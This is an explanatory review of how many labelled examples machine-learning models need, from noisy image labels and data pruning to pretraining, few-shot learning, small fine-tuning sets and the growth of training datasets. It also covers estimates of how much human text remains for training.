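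Larger networks gained more. The detection score rose by 3 points with a 152-layer network but by only 1.87 with a 50-layer one. The review *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a study of Instagram photographs labelled by hashtag also found logarithmic gains, and that model size seemed to limit results in all the studies reviewed. Google later expanded its dataset to nearly 3 billion images. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), the expanded set produced a better model even before training had used as many images as the smaller set contained. The advantage can't have come only from repeating images less often, so the greater variety probably helped.

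### How much wrong labels matter

Sun and colleagues concluded that a large amount of data seems able to make up for label errors. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a task has yes/no answers and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Among examples whose true answer is yes, 80% have the label "yes" and 20% have the label "no", a margin of 60 points instead of 100. Detecting a signal 0.6 times as strong takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples as learning from correct labels. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the margin shrinks to 20 points and the learner needs 25 times as many.

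The retinal experiment is consistent with this. A single doctor's grade is often debatable, but doctors' errors partly cancel out across tens of thousands of images, so one grade per image was enough for training. Wrong labels in a test set do more harm, because they make correct answers count as mistakes.

Clean labels still have an advantage. In Sun and colleagues' detection tests, a network pretrained on 30 million of the noisy images scored 31.9, while one pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million human-checked images scored 34.5. Pretraining on the full noisy set raised the score to 36.8. The two sets differed in more than label errors, but it clearly took many more automatic labels to beat the careful ones.

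The calculation also assumes that the errors are random. If the labelling software labels most tortoise-shell glasses as "tortoise", more data from the same software will only reinforce the mistake. Gulshan and colleagues similarly note that their own system may do badly on subtle signs of disease that most ophthalmologists would overlook.

### The 5,000-label rule

According to a rule of thumb from a 2016 textbook, a deep-learning system will generally perform acceptably with about 5,000 labelled examples per category, and will match or beat people with at least 10 million in total. The rule still gives a useful order of magnitude for image classification, but it works poorly as a general rule.

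CIFAR-10 fits the first half well, with exactly 5,000 training images in each of its ten categories. But the ImageNet competition had at most 1,300 per category, and that was enough for the breakthrough of 2012. In Google's dataset of 300 million images, about 2,000 of the categories had fewer than 20 images each, and training still worked. A network can use what it learns from some categories to recognise others, so one trained on many images of dogs and cats already has most of what it needs to recognise a fox.

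The figure of 10 million is even less reliable. The retinal system performed about as well as ophthalmologists after training on 128,175 images, nearly 80 times fewer. For other tasks, 10 million may be far too few. Hestness and colleagues' curves suggest that going from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to 10 million would cut wrong first guesses by roughly 47%. The same proportional increase in data would cut translation errors by about 23% and the loss in word prediction by about 13%.

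Nothing special happens at 5,000 or at 10 million on any of these curves. Error just keeps falling smoothly.

### Choosing which examples to label

In the experiments described so far, the training examples were a random sample of the available data. In active learning, the developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses it to choose the most informative unlabelled ones, pays for labels on those, and repeats.

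In theory, choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Say a blood test has 1,000 possible results, and a program has to find the cut-off above which patients are ill. With randomly chosen patients, it needs on the order of a thousand labels to find the exact cut-off. If it always requests the label for the patient in the middle of the remaining range, each label rules out half of the possibilities, and ten are enough.

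Photographs are less neatly ordered, and the savings in practice have been much smaller. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a large group of networks on ImageNet and kept the images that the group classified with the least certainty. Training on 80% of the images then gave the same accuracy as training on all of them. The method needed a lot of computing, and it relied on labels that people had already supplied, so it didn't reduce the cost of labelling.

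Sorscher and colleagues studied pruning, which means discarding the examples that add least to a large dataset. Their theory covers a simple classifier that separates two groups with a straight boundary. With n random examples, its error falls as 1/n. A developer with plenty of data should keep the examples close to the boundary, which are the hardest and most informative, but one with little data should keep the easy examples, because the classifier has to get the basics right first. If the developer keeps a smaller share of the examples as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number kept, which is faster than any power law.

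This only works if the developer can tell which examples are informative. In the theory, a preliminary classifier ranks them. If the pool is large and the classifier's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the ordinary power law returns.

Over the range tested, error in experiments on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet did fall faster than the power law predicts. But on ImageNet, even the best rankings allowed only about 20% of the images to be discarded without loss. By comparison, the exponent of 0.309 suggests that discarding 20% at random would raise the error by about 7% of its value. Many rankings that had worked on small datasets did badly on ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because its makers had already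 removed uninformative pictures.

Their most useful result for labelling costs is a way to rank images without labels. It uses a self-supervised network to group similar images, and treats the ones closest to the centre of a group as redundant. It did about as well as the best rankings that use labels, and a developer could apply it before paying for labels, though somebody would still have to collect the full pool of images first. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods like this, which score examples one by one, generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law where it would matter most.

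### Label shortages in 2026

Medicine is still short of labels, partly because laws restrict access to patient data, some scans are expensive and some diseases are rare (Li, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Their experiments in *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* use datasets that are small even next to the ImageNet of 2012. One has 35,126 retinal photographs for training, and another has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories.

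They simulated an even greater shortage by training on 10% and 1% of the retinal photographs, or about 3,500 and 350. Before the network saw any labels, it learned to remove artificial noise from those same photographs, without any extra images. On medical images and recordings such as heartbeats, this preparation worked better than other self-supervised methods. On small sets of everyday photographs, a method that learns to match altered copies of the same picture did better when labels were scarce. Better training can therefore make up for some missing labels, but the best method varies with the kind of data.

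### New hospitals and new cameras

Learning curves can't predict how well a system will do on data from a different source, such as a hospital with different patients or cameras, and adding more labels of the same kind can't fix this. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset before dividing it, so the training and test examples came from the same source. Their curves therefore predict only the benefit of collecting more examples from that source.

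Some of the evidence from retinal scanning is encouraging. Gulshan and colleagues' network did almost as well on the French photographs as on the American ones. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested a deep-learning algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm caught 97% of referable cases, compared with 74% for the human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%.

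Equipment can be a bigger obstacle. Most retinal algorithms learned from images taken with expensive cameras that require drops to widen the pupil. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that these algorithms cannot be used in the settings common in poorer countries. The researchers collected a new dataset of 16,247 eyes, which field workers without technical training photographed with handheld cameras at 20 sites in India. A system trained on those images reached an area under the curve of 0.99, so the method worked with the new camera even though the existing systems did not. *MultiRetNet*, a paper on a newer retinal system, cites work from 2025 which found that such systems also need retraining or recalibration to stay accurate from one hospital to the next.

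## Experiments on how many labels a pretrained model needs

Gulshan and colleagues got better results when they started their retinal network from parameters learned on ImageNet. Pretraining takes this idea much further by using one very large, mostly unlabelled body of data for all tasks, so that each new task adds only a small labelled set. For some tasks, the number of labels needed has fallen from more than a million to a few thousand, a few dozen or none.

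### How a pretrained model learns a new task

A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it gives an answer. In an untrained network the list is close to arbitrary, but after pretraining, inputs that have something in common tend to get similar lists. If pretraining sorted 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 clearly separate groups, one for each kind of object, a person could name every group by labelling just one photograph from each. Real groups overlap, so real tasks take more than one label per group.

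Developers can use these representations in two ways. Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained parameters on labelled examples of the new task. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts an instruction, and perhaps some worked examples, into the prompt (the text that the model continues), and the model follows the pattern. Researchers call this zero-shot learning if the prompt contains no examples, one-shot if it contains one, and few-shot if it contains several. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that fine-tuning usually uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Their own few-shot prompts contained 10 to 100 examples.

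To predict the next words of a long document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, such as a recipe or a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a few examples can be enough because the model treats a prompt the same way and infers what its examples have in common. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 equally likely tasks, and each wrong task has a 10% chance of fitting any given example. After five examples, only about 999 × 0.1^5, or 0.01, wrong tasks still fit on average, so the probability of the right task is about 99%.

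Xie and colleagues trained small models of two quite different designs on artificial text with this kind of structure, and both designs learned from examples in the prompt. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. But this explanation covers only tasks that the model can already represent, because narrowing down the list of 1,000 doesn't help if the right task isn't on it.

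### ImageNet with 1% of the labels

In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google (2020) trained a network on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs but used only 1% or 10% of the labels. With 1%, the network saw fewer than 13 labelled photographs per category.

Chen and colleagues first made two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network learned to represent the two copies similarly to each other and differently from copies of other photographs. After 800 passes over the photographs, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the few labels they had kept. Finally, a large fine-tuned network labelled all the photographs, and a smaller network learned from those labels. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

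These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard network with 24 million parameters:

| Training method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.4% | 56.4% | 76.6% |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Distillation from a larger pretrained network | 73.9% | 77.5% | – |

The full method gave slightly better accuracy with a tenth of the labels than ordinary training did with all of them. Pretraining a network of this size made no difference when every label was available.

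Larger networks made much better use of scarce labels. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, a network with 795 million parameters reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for one with 24 million. For networks trained from scratch on all the labels, the same increase in size raised accuracy by only about 4 points.

The "unlabelled" photographs were images that people had already checked, not a random sample of the web, so a lot of human judgement had gone into them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a tidy dataset may not reflect real uses. Pretraining also helps less when the new images look very different from those used in pretraining. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the benefit of ImageNet pretraining shrank for chest X-rays.

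### Captions instead of labels

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from captions that people had already written for other reasons. Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search terms (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP consists of one network for images and another for text. Each training step used 32,768 images and their captions, and adjusted both networks so that an image and its own caption got similar representations, while mismatched pairs got different ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a model to predict each caption word for word. A simpler model that ignored word order learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times faster, and switching from predicting captions to matching images with captions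 made learning another four times faster.

A user can then build a classifier by writing descriptions such as "a photo of a whippet" and picking the one closest to the image. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. On 16 of 27 datasets, it also beat a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50's representations with the full set of labels.

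Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per category a simple classifier trained on CLIP's representations would need to match CLIP's accuracy when it was given only a written description of each category. The median across datasets was 5.4. For ImageNet it was 16, or about 16,000 labels in total, and for one dataset it was 184. A description can be more useful than a single example because a photograph usually shows several things, and the description makes clear which one matters.

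CLIP did badly on some specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images, finding tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. Few captions on the web contain that kind of information.

CLIP also needed a lot of training, making 32 passes over its data for a total of 12.8 billion images. Better-chosen data can greatly reduce the amount needed. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) reports a CLIP model that trained on 32.7 million targeted images and got 66.2% on ImageNet. OpenAI's version with the same architecture trained on about 12 times as many images and got 68.3%.

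### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, or 256 in total. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller pretrained model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0.

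GPT-3's scores on the individual tasks in that average varied widely. It got 92% on questions about causes and effects, close to the best fine-tuned model's score. When it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it got 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt didn't help much.

Good scores could mean that GPT-3 had seen similar tasks in its training text. To test this, Brown and colleagues invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear there. In one, the model had to recover a word that had a random space or punctuation mark inserted between its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100, which is good evidence that it picked up the task from the prompt. But it solved fewer than 1% of puzzles that required reversing a word's letters, however many examples it got, perhaps partly because it reads tokens rather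 than single letters.

Results on arithmetic were similar. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, and a search for 2,000 of the test problems found only 17 in the training data, so memorised answers can't explain the result. Accuracy fell to about 10% on five-digit additions. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises patterns from its training, and the answer could differ from task to task.

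### Measuring what pretraining is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained some models from scratch on code in the programming language Python, and pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then asked how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss as a pretrained one of the same size. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted

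D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. (These exponents are separate from the α and β of the Chinchilla law.)

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short book. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

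According to the formula, pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model got in fine-tuning. The measured value was closer to 1,000 times, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for a single run.

Using ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, and pretraining is then worth about 72 times the fine-tuning data. Making the model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about the same as using 100 times as much Python. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the fitted constants give a D_T of 545 million characters for the example above, nearly four times the earlier figure.

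The formula holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce. When there was plenty of Python data, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, perhaps because pretraining had made them harder to adapt. Hernandez and colleagues also tested only one target, Python.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), preferred a different formula:

L = E + (G + A/p^α) / f^β

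In this version, p is the amount of pretraining data and f is the number of fine-tuning examples. More pretraining shrinks A/p^α but doesn't reduce G, which represents the mismatch between the two kinds of data. If we set the losses with and without pretraining equal, we find that pretraining multiplies the value of each fine-tuning example by a factor that doesn't depend on f. Even with unlimited pretraining, this factor can't exceed (1 + A/G)^(1/β). So if G is large, no amount of unlabelled data will remove the need for examples of the task itself.

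### From 77,000 prompts to 1,000 examples

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used its predictions as rewards to train the main model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

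That was a tiny amount of data compared with GPT-3's pretraining data, but contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The largest InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) then tested how few examples would be enough by fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned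 on 52,000 examples.

Quality and variety mattered more than quantity. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind barely raised it. Based on this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

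### Reasoning from 1,000 examples, or one

In 2025 several groups found that small training sets could also greatly improve scores on hard mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that two existing models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

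On a 2024 US school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores mean 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. Training on random sets of 1,000 questions gave much lower scores, and training on all 59,000 helped little more than training on the chosen 1,000. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO*, where a model scored 57.1% on the same competition after fine-tuning on 817 examples.

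In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,200 problems. However, they estimated that all but 8.6 percentage points of this gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the right format.

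### Do small sets add new abilities?

Many researchers reply that such small sets bring out a reasoning ability the model already has, rather than teaching it to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws this conclusion from the success of training on 1,000 examples and describes reasoning as latent in the pretrained parameters. If that is right, the data needed for the ability include all the pretraining data as well as the 1,000 examples.

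Two findings support this view. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set correct, so the model can hardly have learned its mathematics from them. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a model at random, and its accuracy still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and they did little for models from other families, which suggests that the gain depended on what this model had learned earlier.

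Other evidence suggests that post-training changes more than a model's style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two models, each trained on 1,000 examples. One used LIMA's general set and the other used examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples gave much better results. The LIMA result may partly reflect how the model was tested, since human judges comparing two chatbot answers tend to reward good style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a pretrained model and a chatbot lies in a small number of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

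More data also improved results. A model of the same size from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples, scored 72.6% on the competition where s1 scored 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match this. They also had the original model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, but this still scored lower than s1. The original model may still have been able to solve more of the problems, because taking the most common answer misses correct solutions that a model produces only occasionally.

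The smallest sets seem mostly to bring out existing abilities, but the gap in results between 1,000 and 800,000 examples is hard to explain by style alone. Small sets also rely on resources that the number of examples doesn't reflect. Muennighoff and colleagues needed a stronger model to write the solutions, and they started from a model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

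### Learning actions from video

A model can also learn the effects of actions from video in which few of the actions are labelled. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4 (2025), a system that learns a simulation of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In one test, the researchers kept the action labels for only 100 hours, or 4% of the video. The model still gained most of a fully labelled version's ability to predict how the game would respond to an action.

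Unlabelled video shows how objects fall, break and move, so the labelled hours only have to connect keys and mouse movements to changes that the model can already predict. The full Dreamer 4 system practised inside its own simulation and became the first to obtain diamonds, a difficult goal in the game, without any live play during training. This is encouraging for robotics, where video is plentiful and recordings of actions are scarce. But all of Dreamer 4's video came from the game it was learning, and a robot may have to learn from videos of people, whose bodies move differently.

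### Unfamiliar tasks

Few-label learning works best when the new task resembles something in the pretraining data, but it has come to work on a wider range of tasks as models have improved. The same essay notes that leading language models can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. It also points to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to work out a new rule from a few coloured grids. Recent results on these puzzles suggest that models with richer representations need fewer examples to learn unfamiliar abstract patterns.

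Physical skills are a harder test. The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, argued that no existing general method could train a model on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then teach it to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he wrote, companies would have used it instead of their far more laborious ones. The essay's author agreed that some algorithms are still missing, but thought a model with the necessary abilities might also be too large for a car's computer.

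## Records of how training datasets have grown

Experiments can measure how much data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Many developers also publish how much data they used, and researchers have collected these figures for thousands of models. Datasets have grown very fast, especially for language models. But developers often use more data than a model's performance requires, and the companies with the strongest models have mostly stopped publishing these figures.

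### How Epoch AI counts data

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of this kind. By November 2026 it tracked more than 3,700 machine-learning models, going back to the 1950s, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The first analysis of dataset sizes, *Trends in training dataset sizes* (2022), used just over 200 models. A model qualified if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, or if the model advanced the state of the art, was clearly important historically, or was put to an important use.

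The researchers measured datasets in data points, with a different unit for each field. A data point is an image in vision, a word in language and speech, and one time step for game-playing systems. Eight hours of speech at 150 words a minute therefore count as 72,000 data points, and 300 rounds of a game with 20 steps each count as 6,000. If the researchers had counted bytes, one very sharp photograph would have counted as much as several ordinary ones, though it probably contains less information than they do. Counting compressed bytes would have made the answer depend on the compression method.

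Each data point counts once toward a dataset's size, however many times the model trains on it. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* compares this to teaching someone to recognise birds from 100 photographs, where the dataset size is 100 even if the learner goes through them several times. Sizes aren't comparable across fields, because a single word and a labelled photograph each count as one data point.

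### Growth rates and doubling times

The 2022 study measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Vision datasets grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.11. Language datasets grew by 0.22, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.28. To get a doubling time, divide the logarithm of 2 by the growth rate *g*. For language this gives

log₁₀ 2 / *g* = 0.301 / 0.22 ≈ 1.37 years, or about 16 months

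Epoch AI later published a much higher estimate for the growth of language datasets, 3.7 times a year. At that rate, they double in size every 0.53 years.

| Estimate | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, 2022 study | 0.09 | 1.2 times | 40 months |
| Language, 2022 study | 0.22 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Language, later estimate | 0.57 | 3.7 times | 6 months |

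Over ten years, the lower rate for language would make datasets about 160 times larger, and the higher one about 480,000 times larger.

Much of the gap comes from the years covered. The language trend in the 2022 study starts in 1990, while the models listed with the later estimate date from 2010 to August 2025. Some notable language models still learned from fewer than 200,000 words until 2014, but after 2016 virtually all of them used more than 100 million. A single line through all these years averages the slow early decades with the fast recent one. The 2022 study found signs of faster growth after 2014 but reported having too few models to be confident.

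The measured growth rate of training compute also depends on which years and models are counted. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. A separate group of much larger models appeared in late 2015, and their training compute doubled about every 10 months.

The rules for choosing models have changed too. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, now sets the threshold for a highly cited model at 5,000 citations. A model can also count as notable if its training cost more than a million dollars. Training cost rises with the amount of data, so this rule favours models with large datasets. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute. These choices may have raised the later estimate.

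Vision datasets grew slowly partly because researchers kept reusing the same ones. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either ImageNet or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Reusing a standard dataset lets researchers compare methods fairly, but it keeps the average size flat even if more images would help. Recommendation systems are an extreme case, since most of those in the 2022 study were entries in a single competition, the Netflix Prize, and used the same data. The confidence interval for growth in the size of their datasets ran from zero to 0.47 orders of magnitude a year.

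The rate of 3.7 times a year appears to be Epoch AI's newest estimate of dataset growth. None of the ten latest entries in its *Data Insights*, up to 3 December 2026, covers dataset size.

The largest training datasets seem to have grown more slowly since then, at least among models with published figures. In Epoch's list, dataset size rose from 370 billion words for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, or roughly 2.5 times a year. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion, 2.4 times as much. Growth of 3.7 times a year would have brought that to about 130 trillion by April 2026. *The Gap Closes Again* reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is one of the largest published figures for 2026. The trend describes language models in general and not only the largest, so a pause of a year or so among the largest doesn't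 refute it, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the rate very far.

### From 60,000 digits to 33 trillion tokens

The figures for language models in this table cover pretraining only.

| Year | Dataset or model | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MNIST | 60,000 images | People |
| 2012 | ImageNet competition | 1.28 million images | People |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 370 billion words | The text itself |
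| 2021 | JFT-3B, Google's image set | 3 billion images | Mostly software |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens | The text itself |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | The text itself |

Datasets could grow to billions of images and trillions of tokens only because developers found ways to train without human labels. The largest dataset in the table that people labelled has about a million images. Crowd workers relabelling ImageNet took 2.6 seconds per image. At that speed, checking 3 billion images once would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than a thousand people. Labelling 15 trillion tokens at one second each would take about two million people a year of full-time work.

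DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Other 2026 models are larger. Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but left the details of its training for a later technical report. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, doesn't give a token count.

### Overtraining

Meta trained a Llama 3 model with about 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 11 times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla, which is about the same size. A larger model could have matched Llama 3 with less text, but it would have cost more to run. Training a small model on extra text to save on running costs is called overtraining.

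The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of the trade-off between model size and training data. With the corrected constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.113 above the floor. Reaching that loss with the least compute would take 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes three times as many, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because the procedure also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters. (This is where the 6 in the formula for training compute comes from.) So the two options compare as follows:

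| | Overtrained model | Cheapest to train |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 186 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations per token in use | 140 billion | 373 billion |

The smaller model takes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ more operations to train but uses about 233 billion fewer for every token it processes afterwards. Its total compute, including training, becomes lower after about 11 trillion tokens of use. In this example, reducing the compute needed to run the model means training it on about 4.6 times as much data.

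These numbers are only illustrative, because the constants come from DeepMind's models and text, not Meta's. If the constants exaggerate the benefit of extra text in long training runs, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* suggests, the larger model would need fewer than 3.3 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.

Some recent small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models whose smallest member has about 1.1 billion total parameters and is meant for devices with little memory and computing power. Its developers pretrained it on 5.03 trillion tokens, or about 4,700 per parameter, compared with the ratio of about 20 that makes the best use of training compute. The smaller model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, or about 1,200 per parameter.

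The ratio is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per parameter, which looks close to the best ratio but counts all 671 billion parameters. The model trained on 400 tokens for each of the 37 billion parameters that are active at a time.

Overtraining probably explains some of the overall growth as well. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. If developers had always divided that compute optimally between model size and training text, the amount of text would have grown by roughly the square root of 5, or 2.2 times a year. The estimate of 3.7 times a year is well above that, though it covers a different set of models and years. Part of the difference also comes from earlier models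 that used too little text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the Chinchilla results in 2022 gave developers good reason to use far more. Because both causes are decisions about how to use computing power, the growth of datasets is poor evidence that general abilities need ever more data, even though more data did improve the models.

### Gaps in the record

The most capable models are largely missing from Epoch's list of language models and their dataset sizes, which has no entry for any version of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. It includes GPT-4, at 4.9 trillion, but Epoch bases its estimate of that model's compute on secondhand reports. Since 2023 the record has consisted largely of open-weight models, and nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether those companies' datasets have also stopped growing.

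Even the listed figures can be far off. Epoch AI labels its entries by certainty, and there should be a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" figure, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. *AI Models*, by Epoch AI, notes that some developers disclose only that they used "trillions" of data points. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day in August 2025, and Epoch lists one at 23 trillion data points and the other at 150 trillion. The second figure would be about half of all the usable text that Epoch thinks exists. It is more likely a product of the estimation method than the size of a real dataset, so treating it as a record may give a false impression of explosive growth.

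Unique and repeated text are also hard to separate. Epoch's definition counts each data point once, but developers usually report the total number of tokens processed. The *LLM-jp-4* figure, for example, is the number of training steps multiplied by the amount of text in each step, so it includes any repeated text. Working out the unique amount requires knowing how many passes the model made over its data, which Epoch AI's *Records* lists for only 809 of 3,731 models (22%).

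For GPT-3 the mismatch is reversed. Epoch lists 370 billion data points, apparently words, which would be nearly 500 billion tokens. Dividing GPT-3's training compute by six times its number of parameters gives only about 300 billion tokens, so training can't have covered the whole dataset even once.

The amount of text in a token varies. *Motif 3* (2026) uses tokens that can span several words, so the text in its 12.5 trillion tokens would take more than 15 trillion, or at least 20% more, in any of the other systems it compared. Token counts can also include text that programs generated or rewrote. By Tramel's tally, such text made up 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4.

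As of June 2026, Epoch had recorded only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention, so the early part of any long-term trend depends on systems that later writers considered important.

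## Estimates of how much human text is left

The largest published training datasets hold a little over 30 trillion tokens. In the best-known estimate of how much public human text exists, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024. They expected language models to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had predicted that good text would run out much sooner, which turned out to be wrong.

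### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google has indexed. They found the share of pages containing a given word in a large sample of clean web pages, then checked how many results Google reports for that word. If the word appears on one page in 1,000 in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages.

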